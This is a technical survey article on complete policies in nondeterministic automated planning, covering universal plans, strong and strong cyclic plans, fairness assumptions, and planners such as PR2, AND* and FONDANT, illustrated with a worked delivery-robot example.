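# Complete policies and recovery from unforeseen states in autonomous systems

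## What a policy is and when it is complete

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with computing in advance which actions will bring a machine, such as a warehouse robot, a spacecraft or a piece of software, to a goal. A program called a planner does this from a description of the machine's surroundings, its available actions and the goal. Classical planners return a fixed list of actions. A fixed list can't adapt when an action doesn't have its intended effect, so planners for problems where this can happen return a policy, which is a rule that maps states to actions. A policy is complete if it gives an action for every state short of the goal that the machine could reach by following it, however its actions turn out.

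A state describes how things stand at one moment, in the terms of the planner's model. An action takes the machine from one state to another, and an outcome is any state in which the action can end. The goal is a set of states that the users would accept as success. In *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) write such a model as a triple (S, A, γ). S contains the states and A the actions, both finite in number, and the function γ gives the set γ(s, a) of possible outcomes of action a in state s. If γ(s, a) is empty, the action is not applicable in s. The model is deterministic if γ(s, a) always has at most one member, and nondeterministic if it can have several. Most work on complete policies assumes full observability, meaning that the machine can tell which state it is in after each action.

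If a modeller knows how likely each outcome is, they can add probabilities to the model, which makes it a Markov decision process (MDP). Ghallab and colleagues sometimes favour leaving probabilities out because the statistics may not exist, invented ones mislead, and in safety-critical work rare outcomes need handling as much as common ones. Completeness depends on which outcomes are possible, regardless of how likely they are.

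### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a start S to a goal G by way of a midpoint M. Sometimes it misses the turning and ends up in a side lane, L. There is also a pit, P, and a loading bay, K. Each action has a cost, which may stand for time or battery charge.

| From | Action | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | go | 2 | M with probability 0.9, L with probability 0.1 |
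| M | go | 2 | G |
| L | shortcut | 2 | G with probability 0.9, P with probability 0.1 |
| L | detour | 3 | M |
| L | return | 1 | S |
| K | drive to S | 3 | S |
| K | drive to M | 4 | M |
| P | none | | |

The model includes the loading bay, K, and two ways to leave it, but no action in the table ends there.

The obvious plan is the sequence "go, go", which delivers the parcel nine times in ten. In the remaining case, the robot is in L after its first action, where the second "go" does not apply. Depending on the hardware, it may then stall or drive into a wall. The robot uses its position in the list to stand in for its position in the building, and after a slip the two no longer match. *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* (Kaelbling, 1987) does not call a robot "reactive" if it follows a plan without checking that its operations are having their intended effects. The paper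 considers such behaviour acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings.

Checking is useful only if the next action can depend on the result. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) gives the example of the instruction "remove block A from the table", which may succeed or leave the block where it was. The next action should differ between the two cases, so a plan here has to be a function of what has happened so far. In the paper's general definition, a policy takes the whole history of states as input. Ghallab and colleagues use a simpler, memoryless kind, which depends only on the current state and is enough for the delivery robot.

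A memoryless policy π is a partial function from states to actions, so some states may have no entry. Where π(s) is defined, it must be applicable in s. To execute the policy, an agent repeatedly observes the current state and carries out the action listed for it, stopping when it reaches a state with no entry. Written as a policy, the list "go, go" becomes two entries, S: go and M: go. The policy delivers the parcel exactly as often as the list did. After a slip, the robot observes L, finds no entry and stops, whereas under the list it would have issued a meaningless command. L is an uncovered state, which a program can at least detect.

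### The universal plan

The idea of preparing a response to every situation in advance goes back to *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987). Robots that reacted to their surroundings already existed, but people had programmed the reactions by hand, and Schoppers wanted a planner to produce them. A classical planning problem has one initial state and one final state. Schoppers gave the planner a goal condition but no initial state, so there was no single course of events to plan for, and the planner had to work out a suitable reaction for each situation it could anticipate. He called the result a universal plan. The robot uses different parts of the plan depending on how the environment behaves, and in this sense one universal plan compactly represents every classical plan for the same goal.

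Schoppers's plans also specified which facts the robot must monitor at each moment, and they allowed for sabotage, in which someone undoes the robot's work. In his doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, Schoppers (1989) compared plans of this type to production systems, which are programs made of condition-action rules, and to industrial control programs. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg credits Schoppers with the term, but he thought the approach was a bad idea, and the two had a long dispute over how large such plans must grow.

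A universal plan for getting the delivery robot to G would have an entry for K, but a planner that starts from S does not need to produce one.

### Which states "every state" means

"An action for every state" can mean at least three things, and much confusion about completeness comes from switching between these meanings.

Under the narrowest reading, only the states that can occur while the robot follows the policy count. This set, R(π), contains the start, and whenever it contains a state s that has an entry, it also contains every member of γ(s, π(s)). A policy is complete if every non-goal state in R(π) has an entry. Planning papers usually call such a policy "closed"; *PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023), for instance, defines a closed policy as one in which every state the policy can reach has an action. The policy S: go, M: go, L: detour has the reachable set S, M, L and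 G. It is complete because all of these states except the goal have entries. P needs no entry because a robot that follows this policy never takes the shortcut.

A wider reading includes every state that some sequence of actions could reach from the start, whichever policy the robot follows, and so adds P. This matters when the robot might carry out a modelled action other than the one its policy selected, because an operator overrode it or a command arrived garbled. It also matters to the planner, which has to search these states before settling on a policy. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* presents algorithms that estimate this set when the initial state is known. A planner can then drop the variables and values that never occur, which leaves a smaller problem to solve. Dropping them is sound as long as the model is right about what can happen. In the delivery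 robot's case, the planner would drop the loading bay, because no sequence of actions in the model leads there.

The widest reading covers every state the model can describe, reachable or not, and so adds K. A policy with an entry for each of these states is total. The three sets have four, five and six members in the example, but their sizes can differ far more in realistic models. Planners usually describe a state by a list of facts that are each true or false, so n facts give 2ⁿ describable states, and thirty facts give more than a billion. The states that a sensible policy can lead to may be a tiny fraction of these.

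No action applies in the pit (P), which is a problem for the definition of a total policy. Aminof and colleagues handle such states by adding a dummy action, here called "wait". The delivery robot then has a total policy, but its entry for P is "wait", which does not help the robot. A policy can therefore cover every state without being useful in all of them, and the standard classification of plans is largely an attempt to describe how coverage and usefulness are related.

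### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) sets out the commonly used classification of plans. A weak plan has some chance of reaching the goal, while a strong plan is certain to reach it. A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. At every point during execution it can still end, and if it ends, it ends at the goal.

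Jensen, Veloso and Bryant, in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, express the same definitions in temporal logic, which shows exactly where they differ. A path is one complete run of events under the plan. The plan is weak if the goal eventually holds on some path from the start, strong if it eventually holds on every path, and strong cyclic if every state along every path still has some path onward to the goal. Every strong plan is therefore also strong cyclic, and every strong cyclic plan is also weak. A plan described as "only weak" can reach the goal but is neither strong nor strong cyclic.

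In the delivery example, the entries for S and M are always "go", and the class of the plan depends only on what the robot does in L.

| Entry for L | States reachable from S | Best class | Actions needed to reach G |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | S, M, L, G | weak | 2, if the robot arrives |
| shortcut | S, M, L, G, P | weak | 2, if the robot arrives |
| detour | S, M, L, G | strong | 2 or 3 |
| return | S, M, L, G | strong cyclic | 2, 4, 6 and so on, with no upper limit |

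With the detour, the longest possible run is three actions, "go, detour, go". With the return, the robot may move from S to L and back any number of times, but it can still reach G from both places. With the shortcut, the plan fails only if the robot slips into L and then falls into P, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The plan is still only weak, because P is a dead end, a state from which the robot cannot reach the goal. The classification puts a policy that succeeds 99 times in 100 in the same class as one that succeeds 90 times in 100. Whether that is a fault depends on how serious a fall into P would be.

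Ghallab and colleagues use other names for nearly the same classes. Their acyclic safe policies are the strong plans, and their cyclic safe policies are the strong cyclic plans that contain a loop, so the two classes do not overlap. They call a policy "unsafe" if it might reach the goal but belongs to neither class. "Unsafe" here means that the policy may fail to reach the goal, not necessarily that it could hurt anyone.

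Their harbour example shows that a policy's class also depends on the goal. A system unloads a container from a ship, parks it and delivers it to a gate. Parking may put the container in either of two parking areas or, if both are full, in a transit area. Delivery from the first parking area leads to gate 1, gate 2 or another transit area, and delivery from the second leads to gate 1 or a transit area. A policy with entries only for the ship, the harbour and the first parking area is unsafe because a container that lands in the second parking area stays there. If either gate is acceptable, adding entries that always move the container forward from the second parking area and the transit areas makes the policy acyclic safe. If only gate 2 is acceptable, no acyclic safe policy exists. The best available policy then sends a container that comes out at gate 1 back into the harbour to try again,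 so it contains a loop.

### What the loops assume

A strong cyclic plan lets the robot try again without limit, so we can conclude that it will arrive only if we assume that its attempts don't fail forever. This assumption is called fairness. As Aminof and colleagues define it, if a run takes action a in state s infinitely often, then each possible outcome of a in s also follows infinitely often. A run in which the robot chooses "go" at S endlessly and lands in L every time is unfair, so the analysis excludes it.

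The same guarantee can also be stated in terms of probability. If every possible outcome has a fixed probability above zero, a robot that keeps trying will succeed with probability one. Here a slip has probability 0.1, three slips in a row have probability 0.001, and an endless series of slips has probability zero. The two approaches agree when the task is to reach a goal. Aminof and colleagues prove that a policy with finite memory reaches its target on every fair run exactly when it reaches the target with probability one, whatever the exact probabilities are. If the policy succeeds on every fair run, it succeeds with probability one, because the fair runs together have probability one. For the converse, suppose some fair run never reaches the target. In a finite model, that run must end up in a group of states that it cannot leave, and because it is fair, it visits all of them, so none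 is a target state. The robot has a positive probability of entering that group, so its probability of success is below one.

The agreement does not hold for goals about the order of events. Aminof and colleagues describe a system with three states in a row, left, middle and right, in which the middle state leads sometimes left and sometimes right. The run "left, middle, right, middle", repeated forever, is fair because both moves out of the middle occur infinitely often. But it never contains the pattern "left, middle, left", which a random process would eventually produce with probability one. Delivering a parcel is not a goal about the order of events, so the distinction does not affect the robot.

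A more pressing question is whether fairness holds for the action at hand. Ghallab and colleagues compare two electrical devices, one with an unreliable power button and one with a broken button. Repeated presses will eventually turn on the first device but never the second, though the first few presses look the same. If the robot slips into L because its wheels skid now and then, "return" followed by another "go" is a sound plan. Suppose instead that someone has locked the door between S and M, and that the robot rolls into L whenever it finds the door shut. The table of actions has not changed and the plan still counts as strong cyclic, but the robot will shuttle between S and L until its battery is flat. The detour does not depend on fairness, which is the main argument for preferring strong plans where they exist.

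*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) lets the modeller assume fairness for some actions and not others, or assume that an action is fair only if certain other actions occur finitely often. Its example is a problem with three non-goal states, two actions and a single possible policy, which solves the problem under some of these assumptions and fails under others. In one failing version, action b is fair only if action a occurs finitely often. A run that cycles through the three states forever uses a in every cycle, so b is not assumed to be fair and may never produce the outcome needed to reach the goal. Calling a policy strong cyclic therefore describes its structure, and the claim that it works also requires justifying the fairness assumption for each action.

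### Why an action everywhere is not enough

A policy can be made complete simply by assigning "wait" to every state that has no action, but this does not guarantee that it reaches the goal. The shortcut policy with "wait" at P has an action for each of its reachable non-goal states, and it still loses one parcel in a hundred.

Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* separates coverage from usefulness more clearly than most papers do. A teleo-reactive program ("teleo" because it is directed towards a goal) is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The robot scans the list from the top and carries out the action of the first rule whose condition is true. It evaluates the conditions continuously, so an action stops as soon as a different rule becomes the first true one. The top rule has the goal as its condition and "do nothing" as its action. The programmer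 then works backwards from the goal, asking at each step what must be true for some action to bring about a condition already on the list.

Nilsson gives two tests for such a program. It is complete if at least one of its conditions is true in every situation. This is completeness in the widest of the three scopes, and corresponds to a total policy. It has the regression property if every condition below the top is the regression of some higher condition through the rule's action, meaning exactly what must hold beforehand for that action to achieve the higher condition. A program that passes both tests is universal. Nilsson observes that a universal program always reaches its goal, barring errors of sensing or execution, because some rule always fires and each action moves the robot up the list.

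One of his examples steers a robot to a given point with three rules: if at the point, do nothing; if facing the point, move; otherwise, rotate. The word "otherwise" makes the list complete. The program works because rotating eventually makes the robot face the point, which satisfies the condition of the second rule. If the last action is changed from "rotate" to "move", the program is still complete, but a robot that starts out not facing the point now drives in a straight line and, on open ground, never reaches it.

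The delivery robot's policy goes into the same form:

1. at G: do nothing
2. at M: go
3. at L: detour
4. at S: go
5. at K: drive to M
6. otherwise: wait

The actions in lines 2 to 5 all normally lead to a condition higher in the list. Line 6 applies only in the pit, P, where waiting does not lead to a higher condition. The program is complete only with line 6, but it has the regression property only without it. Rewriting the program cannot resolve this, because no action leads out of P. This robot therefore has no universal program over all six describable states. At best, a program can be universal for the other five and keep the robot out of P.

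Nilsson's tests do not check whether the robot keeps out of the sixth state. His regression uses only the normal effect of an action, and the normal effect of the shortcut is G, so "at L: shortcut" passes as easily as "at L: detour" does. His guarantee in the face of errors is therefore loose. The robot will get there provided that the environment does not too often frustrate the normal effects of its actions, and he declines to say how often is too often. This is reasonable for slips that only delay the robot, since it lands lower in the list than intended and works its way back up. It can also gain from accidents, since if someone carries it from S to M, it starts from the higher rule. The reasoning fails for a slip that cannot be undone. Guarding against such slips requires checking every outcome of an action, as the definitions of strong and strong cyclic plans require.

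*Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) gives the conditions that a policy must meet, in addition to coverage, to solve a problem in which each action has only one outcome. The policy may allow several moves from a state, and it solves the problem if every run it allows is finite and ends at the goal. This holds if and only if the policy is closed, safe and acyclic. A closed policy never runs out of moves in a state from which the goal is still attainable, a safe policy never enters a dead end, and an acyclic policy allows no infinite run.

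The last condition, that the policy be acyclic, is easy to overlook. One example is a world of stacked blocks where the task is to clear everything off a target block. Two rules suffice. If the gripper is empty and there are blocks above the target, the robot picks one of them up. If the gripper holds a block, the robot puts it down somewhere that is not above the target. If the second rule instead lets the robot put the block anywhere, the robot always has an action to take and can always still reach the goal, but it may pick up the same block and put it back forever. When actions have several possible outcomes and fairness holds, a policy may contain loops, provided that each loop has an exit that chance will eventually take. The loop in the blocks world has no such exit, because the robot's own choices keep it going.

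### Three kinds of surprise

All of these definitions are relative to a model, and a machine in operation can depart from its plan in ways that relate quite differently to that model.

When the robot slips into L, the plan has gone wrong but the model is still correct, because the table lists L as a possible outcome of "go". Jensen and colleagues think that most nondeterminism in real domains comes from occasional failures of actions that are otherwise deterministic. They therefore give each action a primary effect, its usual outcome, and secondary effects, its failures. M is the primary effect of "go" at S, and L is a secondary effect. A complete policy has an entry for every state that it can reach through a modelled slip, so a robot that reaches L will lack an entry for it only if its policy is incomplete.

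The loading bay, K, is different because no modelled action leads there, although the model includes the state and two actions for leaving it. Suppose that a porter lifts the robot onto a trolley and leaves it at K. The policy with the detour is strong and complete but lacks the entry for K that a total policy would have. Schoppers's plans were suited to this case, but a plan computed forwards from S is not.

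The model could include such surprises by making K a possible outcome of every action. A complete policy would then need an entry for K. But the porter might interfere repeatedly as the robot drives back from the bay, so there would be no bound on the number of actions. A strong plan would no longer exist, and the best remaining plan would be strong cyclic, relying on the fairness assumption that the porter eventually leaves the robot alone long enough to reach its goal. Jensen and colleagues note that a strong plan often does not exist because it has to allow for all possible combinations of errors. The choice is between a model that omits some events and one in which hardly anything can be guaranteed.

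There are also states that the model cannot describe. The delivery robot's model records only the robot's location. If a wheel jams at M, or the parcel falls off on the way there, the state description is still "at M". The policy's entry for M is "go", so the robot executes that action despite having a jammed wheel or nothing to deliver. A total policy doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the states that the model can describe. Neither does a catch-all rule like Nilsson's "otherwise", which would at best trigger an action that nobody chose for that situation. Ghallab and colleagues remark that "no model is perfect", and that even a nondeterministic model doesn't guarantee that a policy's actions will be applicable or will produce the predicted states. At K, a robot with a merely complete policy finds no entry and can tell that something is wrong. If a wheel jams at M, the robot does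 find an entry, and it can detect the problem only when "go" fails to bring it to G.

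## Building a complete policy and checking it

A planner can build a complete policy by starting at the goal and working out which states are certain to lead there. It can also start from the machine's initial state, find one way to the goal, and then plan for each thing that might go wrong on the way. Both methods cover only the outcomes listed in the model, so they prepare the delivery robot for a slip into L but not for a jammed wheel.

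### Working backwards from the goal

A backward search keeps a set of solved states, from which the planner has a guaranteed way to the goal. At first the set contains only the goal states. In each round, the planner finds every unsolved state that has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in the set. It adds each such state to the set and records the action in the policy. The search ends when a round adds nothing. Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, write the set after i rounds as Tᵢ. In the notation used earlier, T₀ is the set of goal states, and Tᵢ₊₁ is Tᵢ together with every state s that has an applicable action a with γ(s, a) ⊆ Tᵢ.

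On the delivery robot's model, the search runs as follows.

| Round | State added | Entry | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | G | | |
| 1 | M | go | G |
| 2 | L | detour | M |
| 2 | K | drive to M | M |
| 3 | S | go | M, L |
| 4 | none | | |

The shortcut never qualifies, because one of its outcomes is P, which no round can add. "Return" qualifies too late, because it leads to S, and L already has an entry by the time the planner has solved S. Each action in the resulting policy leads only to states from earlier rounds, so the robot can't loop. The number of the round in which a state joins the set is also the largest number of actions the robot could need from that state, which is three for S.

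The search started from the goal rather than from S, so it also produced an entry for the loading bay, K. The policy covers every state from which a strong plan exists, which is every state except P. *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, by Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, presents a correct and complete procedure for strong planning that returns optimal plans.

A failed search shows that no strong plan exists. Suppose builders close the detour. The search adds M and then K, and stops. It can't add S until L is in the set, and it can't add L by way of "return" until S is in the set. S is missing from the final set, so the search has failed. A strong cyclic plan does exist, but this search can't find it because it never adds two states that depend on each other. MBP, the planner that Cimatti and colleagues built, uses different algorithms for strong and strong cyclic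 plans.

The number of states makes this difficult. Strong planning is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. MBP reduces the work by handling whole sets of states symbolically. FONDANT, the planner in the 2026 paper, uses an input language in which actions and goals can require facts to be true but can't require them to be false. So if the robot is sure to reach G when some set of facts holds, it is also sure to reach G when more facts hold. FONDANT therefore stores only the smallest sets of facts that guarantee reaching G. If the model had twenty extra facts that no action needs, the single fact "at M" would stand for about a million states.

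FONDANT extends its collection of fact sets by selecting an action and, for each of the action's outcomes, a stored set that the outcome should satisfy. The new set contains the action's preconditions and any facts the selected sets require that the outcomes don't supply. FONDANT stores each set with an action and a rank. During execution, the agent finds the lowest-ranked set whose facts all hold and carries out the action stored with it.

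Where no strong plan exists, FONDANT returns a best-effort policy, meaning that no other policy does at least as well for every possible set of outcomes and better for some. The policy follows a strong plan from each state that has one, and otherwise a weak plan where one exists. Best-effort can be a poor guarantee. With the detour closed, L is one action from the goal by the shortcut, so the layered version of the weak search chooses the shortcut, which risks a fall into the pit. A policy with "return" at L would never fall into the pit, but it is also best-effort. Each policy succeeds in some runs where the other fails, so neither is better under the definition.

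### Repairing a weak plan

In a large problem, a backward search may solve mostly states that the machine never visits. PR2, the planner that Muise and colleagues describe, works forwards from the initial state and looks for strong cyclic plans. It gets most of its speed from classical planning, where programs for finding a single sequence of actions are very fast. To use one of these programs, PR2 turns the problem into a determinization. It splits each action into several, one for each outcome, so that "go" at S becomes "go to M" and "go to L". The classical planner can then choose any of these outcomes. Its plan is a weak plan for the real problem because it works only if the chosen outcomes occur.

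PR2 then repairs the weak plan:

1. Find a weak plan from the start and add its steps to the policy.
2. List the states that those steps could lead to if they turn out differently.
3. Take a state from the list. If an existing step handles it, link the two. If not, find a weak plan from there, add its steps, and list their other outcomes.
4. If a state has no weak plan, record it as a dead end and forbid the actions that could lead to it.
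5. When the list is empty, test whether the policy guarantees the goal. If it doesn't, start again with an empty policy but keep the prohibitions.

For the delivery robot, a basic version of this procedure first finds the plan "go to M, go" and adds L to the list of open states. The shortest weak plan from L is "shortcut to G", which adds P to the list. P has no plan, so the procedure forbids the shortcut at L and restarts. The second pass finds the same first plan and lists L again, but now it can use only "detour" or "return" there. Both end in states that already have steps, so either one completes the policy.

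Two refinements in PR2 would avoid the wasted pass here. Before planning for the goal, PR2 tries to "plan locally", that is, to get back to the state that the previous step was supposed to produce. For a robot in L, this state is M, and the detour leads straight there. PR2 also checks every immediate side outcome of a new weak plan before adopting it. If one is a dead end, PR2 records the prohibition and runs the classical planner again to get another plan.

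### Conditions in place of states

PR2's policy attaches actions to partial states, which fix the values of some variables and leave the others open. PR2 computes these partial states by regression, the same backward step as in Nilsson's programs, but applies it to every outcome of an action, not only the normal one. Let p be the condition that should hold after action a has outcome o. The regression rule applies only if o doesn't contradict p, and it treats each variable separately. If a has a precondition on the variable, the regressed condition requires the precondition's value. If a has none and o sets the variable to the value that p requires, the requirement is dropped. Otherwise, any requirement p places on the variable stays the same.

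Suppose the delivery robot's model has a second variable for whether the corridor lights are on, and no action changes it. Regressing "position = G" through "go" at M gives only the condition "position = M", so one entry applies whether the lights are on or off. If the goal also required the lights to be off, regression would keep the condition "lights = off" at every step back to the start.

An action with several outcomes has to satisfy the conditions of all the steps that might follow it. Suppose the detour works only with the lights on. After finding its first weak plan, PR2 has a step for S with the condition "position = S". Once it links the slip to the detour, it regresses the detour's condition through "go" and strengthens the step for S to "position = S, lights = on", because a slip in the dark would leave the robot with no step to take. It then works backwards, strengthening the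 steps that lead to S and those before them, until nothing changes. PR2 strengthens a copy of each step and keeps the original, which may still work on another path.

### Forbidden pairs and guaranteed steps

Regression also lets PR2 learn more from each dead end. When PR2 meets one, it first drops as many variables as it can from the description of the state. After each deletion, it checks whether the goal is still out of reach in a simplified version of the problem, where actions can make facts true but can't undo them. This simplification only makes goals easier to reach, so if the goal is out of reach there, the state is a dead end. For example, PR2 can shorten "position = P, lights = on" to "position = P".

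It then regresses what remains through every outcome that could produce it. This yields forbidden state-action pairs, each consisting of a partial state and an action that the planner must not use in any state matching it. In this example, the only pair is "position = L" with the shortcut. If the pairs forbid every action in a state, that state is also a dead end. If the shortcut were the only action at L, L would be a dead end, which would forbid "go" at S and show that no strong cyclic plan exists. When PR2 finds that the initial state is a dead end, it returns the best incomplete policy it has. It also "poisons" the step that led to a dead end and everything after it, so that it stops working on a part of the policy that it will discard after the current pass.

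PR2 marks the steps that guarantee the goal so that it can tell when the policy is complete. Each step should have a link for every outcome of its action. PR2 finds the steps with a missing link and every step that can lead to one through links, then marks the rest. After the first weak plan, it marks the step for M but not the one for S, which has no link yet for its second outcome. Linking L to M lets PR2 mark both L and S, and the policy is complete once the initial step is marked. PR2 doesn't search separately for a route to the goal because it adds a step only as part of such a route, so a marked step can always still reach the goal.

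Muise and colleagues sketch a proof that PR2 finds a strong cyclic plan whenever one exists. Each failed pass finds at least one new forbidden pair. A finite model has only finitely many pairs, so the passes must end. In the last pass, the planner avoids every part of the problem that has no strong cyclic solution.

### How PR2 performs

Muise and colleagues tested PR2 on 800 problems from 18 domains, allowing 60 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each problem. A domain is a family of problems with the same kinds of action, and each domain in the test had between 8 and 190 problems. To keep the large domains from dominating the score, they added up the share of problems solved in each domain, which makes 18 a perfect score.

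PR2 scored 17.75. Its predecessor PRP, which the same researchers released in 2012 and which uses the same general method, scored 13.65. The next best was Paladinus, with 11.34, the depth-first planner that Pereira, Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning*, introduced. MyND, a heuristic search planner, scored 10.33. FOND-SAT, which translates the problem into logical formulas for a general-purpose solver, scored 8.23. ("FOND" is the usual abbreviation for planning with full observability and nondeterministic actions.)

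Six domains account for 4.06 points of PR2's 4.10-point lead over PRP, and the two planners tie in ten of the others. In one of the six, a bug made PRP report the three simplest problems as unsolvable, which lowered its score by 0.20. PRP solved five problems that PR2 did not, and it produced smaller policies on the larger problems. The advance is therefore concentrated in certain types of problem, several of them from domains that other researchers had designed to mislead planners like PRP.

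The researchers also switched off PR2's features one at a time.

| Feature switched off | Fall in score | Domains where the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for actions that may turn out to be forbidden | 2.84 | triangle tireworld, islands, miner, tireworld-truck |
| Checking a weak plan's side outcomes before adopting it | 1.57 | triangle tireworld, tireworld-truck |
| Full marking of guaranteed steps | 0.76 | tireworld-truck |
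| Poisoning | 0.74 | tireworld-truck |
| Trying the problem with fewer objects first | 0.74 | tireworld-truck |

The penalty in the top row affects the classical planner's estimate of the distance to the goal. The usual estimate ignores what PR2 has learned about dead ends, so the classical planner keeps proposing routes that pass close to them. PR2 penalises actions that might be forbidden rather than excluding them all, because the prohibition may no longer apply by the time the robot gets there. In triangle tireworld, a car may get a flat tyre on any move and needs a spare to go on, and the short routes don't have enough spares. Without the penalty, the share of these problems that PR2 solves falls from 1.00 to 0.28. The evidence for the last three features is weaker, as it comes from a single domain of 74 problems. With any one feature missing, PR2 still outscores all four older planners.

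### Searching through policies

PR2 works on one policy at a time and starts again when that policy fails. AND\*, the algorithm Messa and Pereira present in *A Best-First Search Algorithm for FOND Planning and Heuristic Functions*, keeps a queue of unfinished policies instead. It adapts A\*, the standard method for finding shortest paths. It begins with the empty policy. At each step, it takes the most promising policy from the queue, selects one uncovered state that the policy can reach, and creates a new policy for each action available in that state. It never overwrites a policy's existing entries, so it never generates the same policy twice.

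For the delivery robot, the empty policy has one successor, S: go, which leaves M and L uncovered. If AND\* takes L next, it gets three candidates. It discards the one with the shortcut, because no path leads from P to the goal. Adding M: go to either of the others gives a complete policy with three entries. AND\* looks for the policy with the fewest entries, and by this measure the detour and the return are equally good, even though only the detour limits the number of actions.

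The search depends on a good estimate of how many entries an unfinished policy will eventually need. Messa and Pereira's main idea is that if k states are each more than n steps from the goal, a solution that includes them all needs at least n + k entries. In their example, the first action has three possible outcomes. The initial state and two of the outcomes are five steps from the goal, and the third outcome is four steps away. Counting these four states gives a minimum of four entries, and the longest distance gives a minimum of five. Three of the states are more than four steps away, so the new estimate is 4 + 3 = 7, which is the exact number needed. On 112 problems that every version solved, AND\* generated an average of 8,859 policies when it only counted existing entries, and 461 with the best practical estimate.

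*Policy-Space Search* (Messa and Pereira, 2024) speeds up AND\* further. If two unfinished policies leave the same states uncovered, AND\* keeps only one of them, and it treats symmetrical states as identical. It also gives more weight to the estimated work remaining, so it no longer guarantees the smallest policy. Over 565 problems in 16 domains, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GB per problem, these changes and an earlier test for inescapable loops raised the average share solved from 0.45 to 0.85. PRP and Pereira and colleagues' planner both reached 0.81, and FOND-SAT reached 0.43. The comparison did not include PR2.

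The planners fail on different problems. Messa and Pereira found that running PRP for 18 seconds, the depth-first planner for 22 and AND\* for 115 would have solved all 565 problems. They chose those times after seeing the results, so the combination might do worse on new problems, but the finding suggests that no single search method is best for every domain.

AND\* rates the detour and the return equally because of how it measures policies, and later work changes the measure. Aineto and Scala (2025) judge a policy by both its best-case and worst-case cost in *Cost-Optimal FOND Planning as Bi-Objective Best-First Search*. Their algorithm, BOAND\*, searches for policies where neither cost can be lowered without raising the other. The paper shared the best paper award at the 2025 planning conference ICAPS. For the delivery robot, both policies cost 4 in the best case. In the worst case, the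 detour costs 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, while the cost of the return has no upper limit.

In the most recent comparison, from September 2026, Aminof and colleagues ran FONDANT, PR2 in its strong-planning mode and FOND-SAT on 213 problems that have strong plans, with 30 minutes and 16 GB for each problem. FONDANT solved all 213, PR2 solved 204 and FOND-SAT solved 162. PR2 was usually faster on small problems, solving 139 within 0.2 seconds compared with FONDANT's 92, but it slowed sharply on larger ones. On the 204 problems that both solved, FONDANT averaged 0.5 seconds and PR2 averaged 24.1.

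The difference was larger on nine further problems that have no strong plan. FONDANT proved that each had none, in at most 3.8 seconds, because its backward search shows whether a strong plan exists once there are no more states to add. PR2 either ran out of time or showed only that no plan existed within the size limits it had tried, and FOND-SAT ran out of time on all nine. These results don't apply to strong cyclic plans, which FONDANT doesn't look for.

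### Checking a finished policy

PRP's three wrong answers are a reason to check a planner's output with a separate program. People also edit policies by hand, and a small change can leave a reachable state with no action. The check needs only the model, the policy, the start state and the goal, and it makes two passes.

The forward pass finds the reachable states, beginning with a list that contains only the start state. It takes one state at a time off the list and skips goal states. If a state has no policy entry, or its entry gives an action that doesn't apply there, the pass reports the state as uncovered. Otherwise, it adds every possible outcome of the action to the list, except states it has already seen. The policy is complete if the pass has reported no uncovered states when the list is empty.

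The backward pass marks every reachable state from which the policy can lead to the goal. It starts with the reachable goal states, then marks any reachable state whose action has at least one marked outcome, and repeats this second step until no more states qualify. From any reachable state left unmarked, the policy never leads to the goal. If the forward pass finds no uncovered states and the backward pass leaves no reachable state unmarked, the policy is strong cyclic. Messa and Pereira use the same two conditions, which they call "closed" and "proper", to recognise a solution.

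A stricter version of the backward pass shows whether the policy is also strong. It marks a state only if every outcome of the policy's action there is already marked. This is the rule for solved states in backward search, applied only to the policy's chosen action. With "go" at S and M, the check gives these results.

| Entry for L | Uncovered | Can't reach G | Marked by the stricter pass | Result |
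|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | L | L | G, M | weak |
| shortcut | P | P | G, M | weak |
| shortcut, with "wait" at P | none | P | G, M | complete but only weak |
| return | none | none | G, M | strong cyclic |
| detour | none | none | G, M, L, S | strong |

The forward pass accepts the third policy because of the "wait" at P, and only the backward pass exposes the problem. The backward pass also catches loops with no exit. In an example from Messa and Pereira, a policy has entries for two states, but each state's action leads only to the other, so a machine that enters either one will move between them forever. AND\* checks for such loops while building a policy. When Messa and Pereira disabled this check in the original version, the share of problems solved in a domain called chain-rooms fell from 1.00 to 0.20.

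Neither pass checks whether fairness holds, so "return" is accepted even if someone has locked the door between S and M. When the modeller has stated which actions are fair, a planner can check fairness separately. *Solving QNP and FOND+ with Generating, Testing and Forbidding* describes a method that generates strong cyclic policies, tests each one against the stated assumptions, and excludes failed policies from the rest of the search.

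Each pass looks at every reachable state and outcome once or a few times. This is quick for five states but can be infeasible for a realistic model. In the fifth triangle tireworld problem, PRP's policy has 58 conditions with actions but covers more than 1.5 million complete states. AND\* solves the same problem with a policy of 58 complete states by having the car change its tyres after every move, whether or not one is flat. PR2's marking follows links between conditions, so it never has to list the states that match them.

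### How many states a compact policy covers

A policy made of conditions usually covers many states that the machine would never reach by following it. Armstrong and Muise measured how many in *The Generalizability of FOND Solutions in Uncertain Environments*. They converted each of PRP's policies for 505 problems in seven domains into a logical formula. An action is available if at least one of its conditions holds and no forbidden pair rules it out. The policy covers a state if at least one action is available there. A program called a model counter then computed how many combinations of true and false facts satisfy the formula, without listing them. For comparison, they used PRP's validator to count the reachable states one by one. Both programs had ten minutes per problem.

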